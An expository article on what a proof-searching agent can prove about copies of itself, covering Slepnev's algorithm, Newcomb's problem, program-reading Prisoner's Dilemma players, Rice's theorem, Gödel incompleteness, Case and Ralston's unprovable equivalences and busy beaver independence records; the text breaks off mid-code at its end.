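# Undecidable program equivalence and the gap between provable and actual sameness

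## What must a proof-searching agent prove to recognize a copy of itself?

A proof-searching agent is a computer program that holds a description of its situation, searches for formal proofs that link each of its possible actions to an outcome, and takes the action with the best proved outcome. Such programs interest decision theorists because they replace the vague question of what would happen if the agent acted differently with the exact question of what follows, by logic alone, from the statement that the program returns a particular action.

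A copy of an agent, as the term is used here, is any program that gives the same output as the agent on every input, whatever its code looks like. A predictor may run a copy to forecast the agent's choice, or the agent may meet a copy in a game. The outcome then depends on both programs' outputs, and the agent can connect the two only by finding a proof. This is easy when the copy has the same source code. It can be harder when the copy is written in a different language or arranges its steps differently, and for some copies the agent's axioms yield no proof at all.

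### Slepnev's algorithm

The simplest agent of this kind comes from a blog post. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, imagined a deterministic world with a deterministic agent inside it. The agent is a function, `agent()`, which returns an integer that encodes an action. The world is a function too: `world()` calls `agent()` and returns a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. The agent has the source code of both. Its procedure has two steps:

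1. Search all formal proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "`agent()==A` implies `world()==U`", for any action A and any utility U.
2. When the search ends, take the theorem with the largest U and return its A.

The agent's proof budget is the maximum length of the proofs it searches. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) measures this length in characters rather than lines, because even a three-line proof could contain a line too long to fit on any physical computer. The agent always halts because it searches finitely many proofs and never runs itself.

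Slepnev's test case was Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A predictor sets out two boxes. One holds 1,000. The other holds 1,000,000 if the predictor has forecast that the agent will take only that box, and nothing if it has forecast that the agent will take both. Let action 1 be taking the one box and action 2 taking both. In code:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
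    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The first call to `agent()` is the prediction and the second is the choice. Two theorems are easy to prove. If `agent()==1`, both conditions fail and `world()` returns 1,000,000. If `agent()==2`, both hold and it returns 1,000. Neither proof requires examining the code of `agent()`. The agent compares the two numbers and returns 1.

There is something odd about this. The agent is deterministic and returns only one of the two actions, so one of the two theorems starts from a false premise, and in logic a false premise implies anything. Why should the search not turn up a proof that taking both boxes yields a billion? The reason lies in what the agent does with the winning theorem. Whichever theorem has the largest U, the agent makes its premise true by acting on it, so if the axioms prove only truths, its conclusion must be true as well.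 But `world()` can return nothing except 1,000 or 1,000,000, and it returns the million only when `agent()` is 1. A proof promising a billion would therefore win, come true, and contradict the code. The easy theorem about action 1 is within the budget, so the million is the best proved outcome and the agent takes one box. (A commenter under the post gave a longer version of this argument, which also concludes that the two easy theorems are the only ones of their kind that the agent proves.)

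The agent needs proofs for this, because true implications are not enough. Another commenter illustrated the difference with a world that returns 1,000 if `agent()==1` and 5 otherwise. Suppose the agent is told, and believes, that action 1 implies a utility of 1 and that action 2 implies a utility of 5. It takes action 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than it would have got from action 1. Yet both statements are now true, the first only because its premise is false.

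### A predictor with different code

A reader of Slepnev's post objected that the proof search was unnecessary. The agent could replace every call to `agent()` in the world program with 1, run the result, do the same with 2, and choose the number that gave the better result. Slepnev conceded that the proof search adds little for worlds like the one above. But he answered that it makes a difference when `world()` calls another program, `agent2()`, that provably returns the same value as `agent()`, because `agent()` "will notice it".

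Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, built the example that shows this. The predictor no longer calls `agent()`. It runs `agent2()`, which computes the same output but need not resemble `agent()` in any other way:

```
def world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Substitution now goes wrong. Only one call to `agent()` remains, and changing its value from 1 to 2 adds 1,000 to the total whatever `agent2()` returns, so the method recommends both boxes. The proof-searching agent can do better, provided it finds one extra theorem:

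1. From the two source codes, prove `agent2()==agent()`.
2. Assume `agent()==1`. By step 1, `agent2()==1`, so `box2` is 1,000,000. The last line adds nothing. Hence `agent()==1` implies `world2()==1000000`.
3. Assume `agent()==2`. By step 1, `agent2()==2`, so `box2` is 0. The last line adds 1,000. Hence `agent()==2` implies `world2()==1000`.
4. The larger utility belongs to action 1, so return 1.

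Nesov calls the two implications together a "moral argument" for action 1, a statement whose proof justifies taking that action. The whole argument depends on the equation in step 1. Without it, assuming `agent()==1` determines the last line of the program but not `box2`, so the agent has to decide on some other basis.

A proof of step 1 has to compare the two programs without determining their common output. It might show, for instance, that both go through the same proofs in the same order and apply the same rule at the end, so that whatever one returns, the other returns too. It cannot work out the two outputs separately and observe that they match, because the agent cannot prove its own action with any of its budget to spare, as comments under Nesov's post explain. Suppose the agent proved `agent()==1` with budget left. In a few more lines, it would prove that `agent()==2` is false, and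 therefore that `agent()==2` implies a utility of a billion. The agent would act on that and return 2, which would make its first theorem false.

Nesov points out that neither `world()` nor `world2()` has any parameters. Each is a constant program whose code fixes its output, and the places where `agent()` appears only hint at how that output depends on the agent. These hints can mislead. In a third version, `world3(action)`, the agent's choice is an explicit parameter while the predictor still runs `agent2()`, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the agent controls only the parameter. Nesov recommends substituting the agent's code for the parameter, ignoring where it was inserted, and using proof search to find the dependencies from scratch. In a comment under Slepnev's post, he gave a more extreme example in which the world program contains `agent1()` and `agent2()`, while the agent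 knows its own code as `agent3()`. Since `agent3()` appears nowhere in the world program, the agent's influence there consists entirely of what it can prove about `agent1()` and `agent2()`.

### The axioms behind the proofs

A proof starts from axioms, so the choice of axioms determines which copies the agent can recognize. A theory here means a list of axioms that a computer can check, and everything that follows logically from them.

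Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the natural numbers. It has axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, as well as induction, by which a statement holds of every number if it holds of 0 and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA also has theorems about what programs return and what other theories prove. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, is much stronger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, it is more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* notes that ZFC proves everything PA proves, once statements about numbers are translated into statements about sets.

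A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves about the numbers is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency. For example, if PA is consistent, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives a theory that is still consistent but has a false axiom. The argument that Slepnev's agent takes one box relied on soundness, because it took a statement to be true on the grounds that the axioms prove it.

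Two theorems limit what a theory can prove about its own proofs. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", □φ for the arithmetical sentence which expresses that φ has a proof in T, and Con(T) for the sentence which expresses that T proves no contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic in it proves its own consistency:

If T is consistent, then T ⊬ Con(T).

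Löb's theorem states that if such a theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it already proves φ:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Gödel's theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction, as Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out.

Both theorems limit what the agent can prove about its own proofs. After finding the two easy theorems about Newcomb's problem, the agent cannot prove that no better proof will turn up. If it could, it could conclude that it will return 1 and that `agent()==2` is therefore false, which would make the promise of a billion provable after all. A commenter under Slepnev's post raised this worry, then resolved it in an edit to the same comment by pointing out that the agent can rule out further proofs only by assuming its own axioms are consistent, which it cannot prove. (With a finite budget, a brute-force check of every proof within it would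 also settle the matter, but that check, written out as a proof, is too long for the budget.) Löb's theorem blocks a shortcut to step 1 above, in which the agent would establish in advance that any proof of `agent2()==agent()` is trustworthy and rely on that instead of proving the equation. If its theory proves "if this equation is provable, it is true", then its theory also proves the equation.

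### Programs that read each other

Recognition matters just as much between two choosers as it does between the chooser and the predictor in Newcomb's problem. The usual setting with two choosers is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects. In Critch's version, both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so textbook game theory predicts that both will defect and get 1 each, although both would get 2 if they cooperated.

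The prediction changes if the players are programs and each reads the other's source code before it moves. Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz each described a program that exploits this, which Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) named CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. (By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can contain a usable description of its own code. Programmers know this from quines, which are programs that print themselves.) Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. CliqueBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

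CliqueBot's weakness is that it recognizes only exact copies of its source code. In Critch's example, someone adds a comment to the code, which doesn't change what the program does, and the original defects against the new version. A CliqueBot written in C++ and one written in Python also defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable source codes, but would have to identify its twins beforehand, and CliqueBot would still defect against any the programmer missed.

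Slepnev's agent can cooperate with the twin that has the extra comment. Suppose it plays this game against `agent2()` and proves `agent2()==agent()`. Cooperating then implies that both cooperate and the agent gets 2, while defecting implies that both defect and it gets 1, so it cooperates. A commenter on Slepnev's post made this argument, and someone who replied accepted it but called the supposition "rather strong". It is strong because proofs can be hard to find and because this one relies on the game being symmetrical. Slepnev observed that a small change to the payoffs that breaks the symmetry puts the agents "back to square one". The two programs would then be maximizing different quantities, and comparing their code would no longer show that their outputs match.

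In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give their programs a proof-search function. It takes a budget k, an opponent and a statement, and returns True exactly when a fixed proof system contains a proof of the statement no longer than k. They assume that the system is sound, so a successful search guarantees that the opponent behaves as the statement describes. They checked their results in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer verifies each proof. The same framework includes CliqueBot, which does not use the proof search.

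### Textual, provable and actual sameness

CliqueBot and Slepnev's agent apply different tests, and the payoffs depend on a third condition. Two programs are textually the same if their source code is identical. They are provably the same in a given theory if the theory proves that they give the same output on every input. They are actually the same if they give the same output on every input, whether or not anyone can prove it. The money in Newcomb's second box depends on what `agent2()` returns, so it depends only on actual sameness. Since `agent()` and `agent2()` take no input, sameness for them reduces to the single equation in step 1.

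Each of these relations takes in more pairs of programs than the one before it. Identical text gives a trivial proof of identical output, so textual sameness implies provable sameness. The converse fails for the following pair, invented for illustration:

```
def double_a(n): return n + n
def double_b(n): return 2 * n
```

CliqueBot's test distinguishes a program that computes n + n from one that computes 2 · n. PA proves by induction, in a few lines, that n + n = 2 · n for every n, so the two programs provably compute the same function.

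If a theory is sound, any two programs it proves the same are actually the same. For programs that halt on every input, consistency is enough. Suppose a theory containing PA proved two such programs the same although their outputs differed on some input, say 17. Running both on 17 takes finitely many steps, and PA can verify each step, so the theory would also prove that the outputs differ, which would make it inconsistent. Therefore, if an agent always halts and its axioms are consistent, it will never wrongly prove that another program that always halts is a copy of itself.

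Errors in the other direction are possible. This pair, also made up for the purpose, shows one:

```
def zero_a(n): return 0
def zero_b(n): return 1 if n encodes a PA proof of "0 = 1" else 0
```

Checking whether a number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1 is mechanical, so `zero_b` always halts. If PA is consistent, no number does, so `zero_b` always returns 0 and the two programs are actually the same. But a proof in PA that they agree on every input would also prove in PA that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. An agent that reasons in PA therefore cannot recognize this pair, however long it searches, but an agent that reasons in ZFC can, because ZFC proves that PA is consistent.

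## Why do true but unprovable cases of sameness exist, and what do they look like?

No choice of axioms would let an agent recognize all its copies, so the gap illustrated by `zero_a` and `zero_b` is not unique to PA. Every sound theory that includes PA misses infinitely many copies of every program, and some of the missed copies are hardly longer or slower than the original.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

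The best-known limit on analyzing programs is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns what programs compute, as opposed to what their code looks like. The lecture notes *Rice's Theorem* state it in terms of equivalence. Two programs are equivalent if they halt on the same inputs and return the same output wherever they halt. (This extends the idea of a copy to programs that run forever on some inputs, since a copy must then run forever on the same ones.) A set of programs respects equivalence if it never contains one of two equivalent programs without the other, and it is nontrivial if it contains some programs but not all. Rice's theorem is then a single sentence:

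Every nontrivial set of programs that respects equivalence is uncomputable.

The set of an agent's copies is uncomputable, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary program as input, always halt, and correctly answer whether that program is a copy. This follows from Rice's theorem because the set contains the agent but not every program, and any program equivalent to a copy is also a copy. The theorem does not apply to CliqueBot's test, which checks for a particular text, because equivalent programs can have different texts.

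People sometimes take Rice's theorem to rule out much more than it does. The forum post *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* objected to thought experiments in which one agent reads another's source code and works out some property of it. The poster argued that the theorem makes this impossible, even between clones, and that an agent could not reliably determine from its own code which decision theory it follows.

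The replies pointed out the mistake. Rice's theorem rules out a single test that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular program. No general test for halting exists either, yet anyone can prove that a program consisting only of `return 0` halts. One reply mentioned Idris and Coq, programming languages in which every program that passes the compiler's type check halts. These languages don't violate any theorem, because their checkers also reject some programs that would have halted. Another reply objected that the poster's reasoning "proves too much", since it would imply that nobody can prove anything about any program.

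A proof-searching agent resembles the type checkers. It accepts the programs it proves equivalent to itself and reaches no verdict on many others. Rice's theorem allows this but doesn't identify any particular copy that the agent can't prove equivalent to itself. The replies don't rule out that every copy has a proof that a long enough search would find.

### Why every sound theory misses some copies

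We can exclude that possibility by comparing two lists. The first contains the programs that a theory T proves equivalent to a given policy `f`. A computer can produce this list by generating the proofs in T one by one and recording each program q for which it finds a proof of "q is equivalent to `f`". Case and Ralston (2016) rely on the same fact in *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties*, where their programs run an automatic theorem prover for T.

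The other list would contain all the programs that are actually equivalent to `f`, and no computer can produce it. The argument for this adapts a standard construction, with a program made up for the purpose. Let `f` be a policy that halts on every input and returns one of two actions, and let `other` swap the two. Take any program M that runs without input:

```
def f_watch(n):
    if M halts within n steps: return other(f(n))
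    return f(n)
```

If M never halts, `f_watch` is a copy of `f`. If M halts after, say, 1,000 steps, the two programs give different outputs on every input from 1,000 on. If a computer could list all the copies of `f`, we could run that listing alongside M and wait until either M halted or `f_watch` appeared on the list. Exactly one of these would eventually happen, which would tell us whether M halts. This procedure would work for every M, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists, so no computer can list all the copies of `f`.

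The Rice–Shapiro theorem generalizes this point. A computer can list a set of programs that respects equivalence only if finitely many of a program's inputs and outputs are enough to place it in the set. A single run can show that a program returns 1 on input 5, so the set of such programs meets this condition. The set of copies of `f` does not, because a program that matches `f` on finitely many inputs may still differ on another.

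If T is sound, every program on its list is a copy of `f`, but the list cannot contain all the copies, because no computer can list them all. Infinitely many must be missing, since if only finitely many were, a programmer could add them by hand and complete the list. Adding axioms doesn't close the gap. If the new axioms are true and a computer can check which sentences are axioms, the enlarged theory is still sound and a computer can still list its theorems, so the same argument applies.

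Since `f` and `f_watch` always halt, the argument also holds for a theory that includes PA and is consistent but not sound.

*The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009), a survey of small Turing machines, describes the same gap in terms of halting. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape. For a theory such as PA or ZFC, according to the survey, there is a machine that never stops on a blank tape, although the theory does not prove this. If M is such a machine, `f_watch` is a copy, but the theory does not prove that it is.

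### A copy that checks for contradictions

The listing argument shows that missed copies exist without producing one. The simplest way to build one is to extend the trick behind `zero_b` from a constant program to any policy. Let the input n encode the situation, for instance the source code of an opponent, and suppose PA proves that `f` always halts:

```
def f_pa(n):
    if n encodes a PA proof of "0 = 1": return other(f(n))
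    return f(n)
```

The following reasoning is simple enough for PA to carry out:

1. If PA is consistent, no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. The condition is never met, so `f_pa` returns whatever `f` returns.
2. If PA is inconsistent, some number does encode such a proof. On that number `f_pa` returns the other action, so the two programs differ.

PA therefore proves that sameness and consistency stand or fall together:

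PA ⊢ (for every n, `f_pa(n)` = `f(n)`) ↔ Con(PA).

As with `zero_b`, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA cannot prove the left side unless PA is inconsistent, in which case the two programs differ.

Testing doesn't help the agent here. PA can check step by step that 12 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, and conclude that `f_pa(12)` equals `f(12)`. It can do the same for every other number. But although PA proves each of these infinitely many equations separately, it does not prove the general statement that `f_pa(n)` equals `f(n)` for every `n`.

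A person who reads the code can tell almost at once that the condition will never be met. They rely on the premise that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove but ZFC can. ZFC proves that the set of natural numbers exists, that every axiom of PA is true of that set, and that logical steps lead only from truths to truths. Since 0 = 1 is false of the natural numbers, no proof from PA's axioms ends in it. ZFC therefore proves Con(PA) and that `f_pa` is equivalent to `f`.

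The same construction works for ZFC. Let `f_zfc` be the program above, except that it looks for a ZFC proof of 0 = 1. By the same two steps, PA proves that the consistency of ZFC is equivalent to `f_zfc` being the same as `f`. ZFC proves this equivalence too, so unless ZFC is inconsistent, it cannot prove the sameness, and neither can PA, which is weaker. Adding Con(ZFC) as an axiom gives a theory that can prove it, but that theory, if consistent, cannot prove that a program looking for contradictions in the new theory is the same as `f`.

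### A copy that runs a Goodstein sequence first

Unprovable sameness can also arise in programs that, unlike `f_pa` and `f_zfc`, don't mention proofs in their code. One example comes from a sequence that Reuben Goodstein described in 1944. The first step writes the starting number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way, so that 4 becomes 2². It then replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. The next step writes the result with powers of 3, replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. From 3 the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4 it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 120 million digits.

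Goodstein proved that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. His proof uses ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. Replacing the current base with ω, the smallest infinite ordinal, turns each term of the sequence into an ordinal. Changing the base from 2 to 3 leaves this ordinal the same, because ω replaces either base, but subtracting 1 makes it smaller. No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so the original sequence must end. This proof works in ZFC, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that the result has no proof in PA.

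A copy built from this (again made up for illustration) contains nothing about proofs:

```
def f_goodstein(n):
    run the Goodstein sequence from n until it reaches 0
    return f(n)
```

`f_goodstein` returns the same value as `f` unless it runs forever. This can be proved in PA, so a PA proof that the two programs are the same would yield a PA proof that every Goodstein sequence ends. Kirby and Paris's theorem shows that no such proof exists. An agent reasoning in PA therefore can't recognize `f_goodstein` as a copy of `f`, but an agent reasoning in ZFC can.

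An even shorter program can play the same part. FrenzyMath, a group that checks mathematics by computer, worked on the Laver function F, which takes only a few lines of Python to define. F(0) to F(3) are 0, 1, 2 and 4, while F(4) is too large for any computer to store. Renrui Qi proved that PA does not prove that the program for F halts on every input. The proof assumes I3, an axiom that asserts the existence of extremely large infinite sets and goes far beyond ZFC. According to FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026), the group repaired parts of the proof and formalized it in Lean. A policy that computes F(n), discards the result and then returns `f(n)` is thus another copy that PA misses, if I3 holds. (Laver's own argument that F halts on every input also uses I3.)

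Both copies are extremely slow. On input 4, `f_goodstein` would not return an action within the lifetime of the universe. Anyone who cares only about programs that answer in reasonable time could dismiss them.

### Case and Ralston's copies

Case and Ralston's main result rules that out. Their title alludes to a contest for writing C programs that are as hard to understand as possible, but they wanted programs that are easy to understand and that a strong theory still cannot prove correct.

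Their theory T may be any sound theory that includes PA. PA and ZFC qualify (assuming that they are sound), and so does ZFC with a true axiom about very large infinite sets. Given any program p, they construct two candidates. In the notation used so far, these are:

```
def p_plus(x):
    if T proves "p_plus is equivalent to p" within x steps: return p(x) + 1
    return p(x)

def p_zero(x):
    if T proves "p_zero is equivalent to p" within x steps: return 0
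    return p(x)
```

Kleene's recursion theorem lets each candidate, like CliqueBot, refer to its own code. At least one of the two is a copy of p that T cannot prove to be a copy. The proof depends on how many inputs p halts on.

Suppose p halts on infinitely many inputs. Then `p_plus` is the missed copy. If T proved `p_plus` equivalent to p, say in 500 steps, the two programs would be equivalent, because T proves no falsehoods. But from input 500 on, `p_plus` would return p(x) + 1 wherever p returns p(x), and p halts on some of those inputs. This contradicts their equivalence, so T has no such proof. The condition in `p_plus` is therefore never met, so `p_plus` always does what p does.

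Now suppose p halts on only finitely many inputs. Then `p_zero` is the missed copy. If T proved `p_zero` equivalent to p in 500 steps, the equivalence would again be true. But `p_zero` would then return 0 on every input from 500 on, so it would halt on infinitely many inputs, unlike p. So again there can be no proof, and the condition is never met.

Neither `p_plus` nor `p_zero` gives an unprovable equivalence for every p. If p is a bare infinite loop, `p_plus` never halts either, whatever its condition does, and PA can prove that p and `p_plus` are equivalent. If p returns 0 on every input, `p_zero` also returns 0 whichever branch it takes, and PA can prove that p and `p_zero` are equivalent.

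The missed copy, call it q, is also nearly as short and fast as p. Case and Ralston show that there are small constants c and d, the same for every p and x, such that

time of q on x ≤ c · (|p| + |x| + time of p on x),

|q| ≤ d · |p|,

where |p| and |x| are lengths in binary digits. To keep the test cheap, they slow down the theorem prover inside q so that checking its progress takes time proportional to the length of x and of the sentence it is trying to prove. The delay doesn't affect the argument, since if there were a proof, the slowed-down prover would still find it for some large enough x. Because q is only slightly longer and slower than p, neither its length nor its running time can explain why T misses it.

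Someone who already trusts T can easily see that q is a copy, but as with `f_pa`, they rely on a fact that T cannot prove, in this case that T proves no falsehoods.

Case and Ralston use a remark by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to ask whether q is really the same as p in every sense that matters. Putnam argued that all short, fast programs for deciding which strings of symbols are grammatical formulas of propositional logic are so similar that together they amount to an intrinsic grammar. Applying the construction to one of these programs produces another short, fast program that accepts exactly the same formulas, although T cannot prove that it does. Case and Ralston take this as a reason to doubt Putnam's claim, but they concede that q differs slightly from p because it performs a test that p doesn't. That difference matters to someone asking what grammar people have in their heads. A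 predictor can still use q as a copy of p, because its forecast depends only on outputs.

### Why no recipe always picks the right candidate

The theorem shows that one of the two candidates works, but not which one. That depends on whether p halts on infinitely many inputs, which no program can decide in general, by Rice's theorem. Could another construction avoid this question and turn every p directly into a copy that is not provably equivalent to p in T?

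Case and Ralston prove that it could not. Suppose a computable recipe g turned every program p into a program g(p) that T does not prove equivalent to p. By the recursion theorem there is a program p₀ that, on input x, first computes g(p₀) and then runs the resulting program on x. The proof then takes three steps:

1. By construction, p₀ does whatever g(p₀) does, and PA proves this.
2. Computing g(p₀) takes finitely many steps and produces a definite program q₀. PA can verify that calculation.
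3. PA therefore proves that p₀ is equivalent to q₀. Since T includes PA, T proves it too, and the recipe has failed on p₀.

The argument does not assume that g(p) is actually equivalent to p, so a recipe meant to produce programs that merely lack a proof of equivalence would fail in the same way.

The recipe "always choose `p_plus`" shows where the failure occurs. Here p₀ runs its own `p_plus`, which performs its test and then runs p₀ again, so the cycle repeats forever. Neither program ever returns anything, which is why PA can prove them equivalent.

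This obstacle does not arise for most agents in decision theory. A policy that always returns an action halts on infinitely many inputs, so `p_plus` is always the right candidate. Anyone who has the code of such a policy, and knows that it always halts, can write a copy that T cannot prove equivalent to the original. The method fails only when it has to handle arbitrary programs, including those that may run forever.

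### Languages in which only identical programs are provably the same

Each missed copy so far has been a particular program, but Case and Ralston's last theorem concerns an entire programming system, which is a numbering of programs together with a rule for what each one does on each input. They call a system acceptable if programs can translate back and forth between it and ordinary Turing machines.

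A simpler system from earlier in their paper contains the main idea. Its rule for running program p on input x is:

- If T proves within x steps that some two different programs of this system are equivalent, return p, the program's own number.
- Otherwise, run p on x as usual.

Suppose T did prove that two different programs are equivalent, and that the proof took 500 steps. On input 500, every program would then return its own number, so no two programs would be equivalent and T would have proved a falsehood. Since T is sound, it has no such proof. The special clause therefore never applies, and the system runs every program exactly as the usual one does. It therefore contains infinitely many pairs of different but equivalent programs, none of which T can prove equivalent.

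In the new system, a recipe is easy to find, since any change to a program's text that leaves its behavior alone produces a copy that T can't prove equivalent to the original. This doesn't contradict the result about recipes, because the proof about p₀ requires T to verify three things about the programming system: a program that runs all other programs, a program that chains programs together, and the recursion theorem. Case and Ralston show that T cannot verify all three for the new system. T doesn't even prove that the new system and the usual one are the same.

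The last theorem suggests that T's failure to prove the equivalences is not due only to how little it can verify about the system. In the system the theorem describes, PA proves that a specific program correctly chains any two others, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. Yet there is no pair of different programs that T proves equivalent, and T doesn't even prove that such a pair exists. Case and Ralston had to exempt the chaining program and everything it produces from the special clause, under which each remaining program p would return a power of a prime number specific to p. Most of the long proof shows that, if the clause ever applied, chains built from these programs would also all differ from one another.

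In such a system, an agent that reasons in T does no better than CliqueBot, because it can prove that a program is its copy only if the text is identical. Yet every program does exactly what it does in the ordinary system, where PA easily proves, for instance, that repeating the last instruction of a Turing machine changes nothing. The only difference is how T describes the rule for running programs. Which copies an agent can recognize therefore depends on both the strength of its axioms and the description of the programming language it starts with.

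A similar effect occurs in simulation. A predictor may forecast choices with a universal program, which can run any other program. Case and Ralston build one system in which T proves exactly one program universal, and another in which T proves none universal, although both contain infinitely many universal programs.

### How small the extra code can be

Each of these copies is the original plus either a condition that is never met or a computation that is certain to end. Turing machines provide a way to measure how little extra code is needed to make the sameness unprovable. A machine's size is usually its number of states, with two symbols, 0 and 1, on the tape. If a machine with n states never halts and ZFC cannot prove this, using it as M in `f_watch` gives a copy of `f` that ZFC cannot prove equivalent to `f`. The extra code is the machine's table, which has two entries per state, and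 a few lines to run it.

One such machine generates every proof in ZFC and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1. Riebel (2023) explains in *The Undecidability of BB(748)* that a ZFC proof that this machine never halts would be a ZFC proof that ZFC is consistent. Stefan O'Rear built a version with 748 states, which *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) describes as explicitly looking for a contradiction in ZFC.

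O'Rear was improving on Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, who asked whether the smallest possible size was nearer to 10 states or to 1,000,000. Their own machine had 7,910. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* tracks the records since then, which include:

| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
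| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The current record is 215 states. When *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) appeared, the machines with 636 and 432 states were still awaiting verification. The three smallest machines in the table come with proofs checked in Rocq (formerly Coq). The table is for ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but by a theorem of Joseph Shoenfield, ZF and ZFC prove exactly the same machines never to halt.

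Much of the reduction in states comes from searching for contradictions in a simpler theory that is consistent exactly when ZFC is. Wade's machine therefore leaves out the axiom of regularity, one of the axioms of set theory. The theory behind the 230-state machine appears to need only a single pattern of axioms, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematics forum Mathstodon.

If ZFC can't prove that a machine never halts, neither can PA, but PA also fails for some smaller machines. A later post by theHigherGeometer (2026) reports a 192-state machine, found on 16 November 2026 with the help of ChatGPT, that halts if and only if a set theory called New Foundations is inconsistent. New Foundations is stronger than PA and weaker than ZFC, so ZFC proves that this machine never halts and PA does not. If M is this machine, ZFC can prove that `f_watch` is a copy but PA can't,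 as with `f_pa`. If M is the 215-state machine, neither can prove it, as with `f_zfc`.

The missing information can be a single number. Let BB(n) be the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting when started on a blank tape. An agent given the true value of BB(215) as an extra axiom could conclude that the 215-state machine runs forever if it is still running after that many steps. If ZFC is consistent, the machine is still running then, and even PA can verify a finite run. The agent could therefore prove that the machine never halts and recognize the copy. It follows that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove the value of BB(215) or of BB(n) for any larger n.

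ZFC can settle every machine with up to five states. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870 by analyzing more than 181 million machines, and BusyBeaverWiki notes that the proof uses nothing beyond ZF. The smallest machine that ZFC cannot settle therefore has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson conjectures that there is a 20-state machine that ZFC cannot settle and a 10-state machine that PA cannot settle. Small machines can also encode open problems. One with 25 states halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is false, so an agent that met a copy built around it would have to prove the conjecture before it could recognize the copy.

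## When is a copy hidden by incompleteness, and when only by the length of the proof?

When an agent fails to recognize a copy, the logical form of the claim that the two programs are the same determines whether a larger proof budget would help or only new axioms would. The missed copies built so far are policies, which have to match the original on every input. By contrast, Slepnev's agent and the predictor in `world2()` take no input, and PA proves `agent2()==agent()` whenever it is true. Such an agent can still miss a copy, but only because the proof is too long for its budget.

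### Programs that take no input

A halting statement says that some computation stops with a given result, for example that `agent()` returns 1. (Logicians call such statements Σ1 sentences.) PA proves every true halting statement. Case and Ralston wrote out a proof because they knew of none to cite:

1. Whether program p returns y on input x within t steps is a mechanical question. Anyone can run p for t steps and look.
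2. Gödel showed that PA proves every true instance of a relation that a computer can check in this way.
3. If p does return y on x, it does so after some number of steps, say 4,000. By step 2, PA proves that p returns y on x within 4,000 steps.
4. PA infers that there is a number of steps within which p returns y on x, which is the halting statement.

Suppose `agent()` and `agent2()` both return 1. PA proves that each program halts with output 1, and therefore that `agent() = agent2()`. If the two programs return different actions, PA proves that too, so incompleteness doesn't hide whether the actions match. Even Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory without induction, can verify such runs. Pudlák's *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998) gives a polynomial bound on the length of these proofs in terms of the length of the run.

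All this assumes that both programs halt. If PA is consistent, a program that searches for a contradiction in PA is equivalent to an infinite loop, since neither ever returns anything, but PA cannot prove that they are equivalent. Programs like these never choose or predict an action, though.

### Why the proof does not fit

The proof in steps 3 and 4 records the agent's whole run, including its search. Suppose proofs use an alphabet of 30 characters and the budget is 1,000 characters. The agent then checks about 30¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, a number with 1,478 digits, to see which are proofs. A record of that run is far too long for an agent that reads proofs of at most 1,000 characters.

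A cleverer proof of `agent()==1` might skip most of the run, but it would still be too long, because the agent cannot prove its own action and still have budget left.

This has an odd consequence for the simplest copy imaginable. In the original version of Newcomb's problem, the agent returns 1, so the following program is a copy of it:

```
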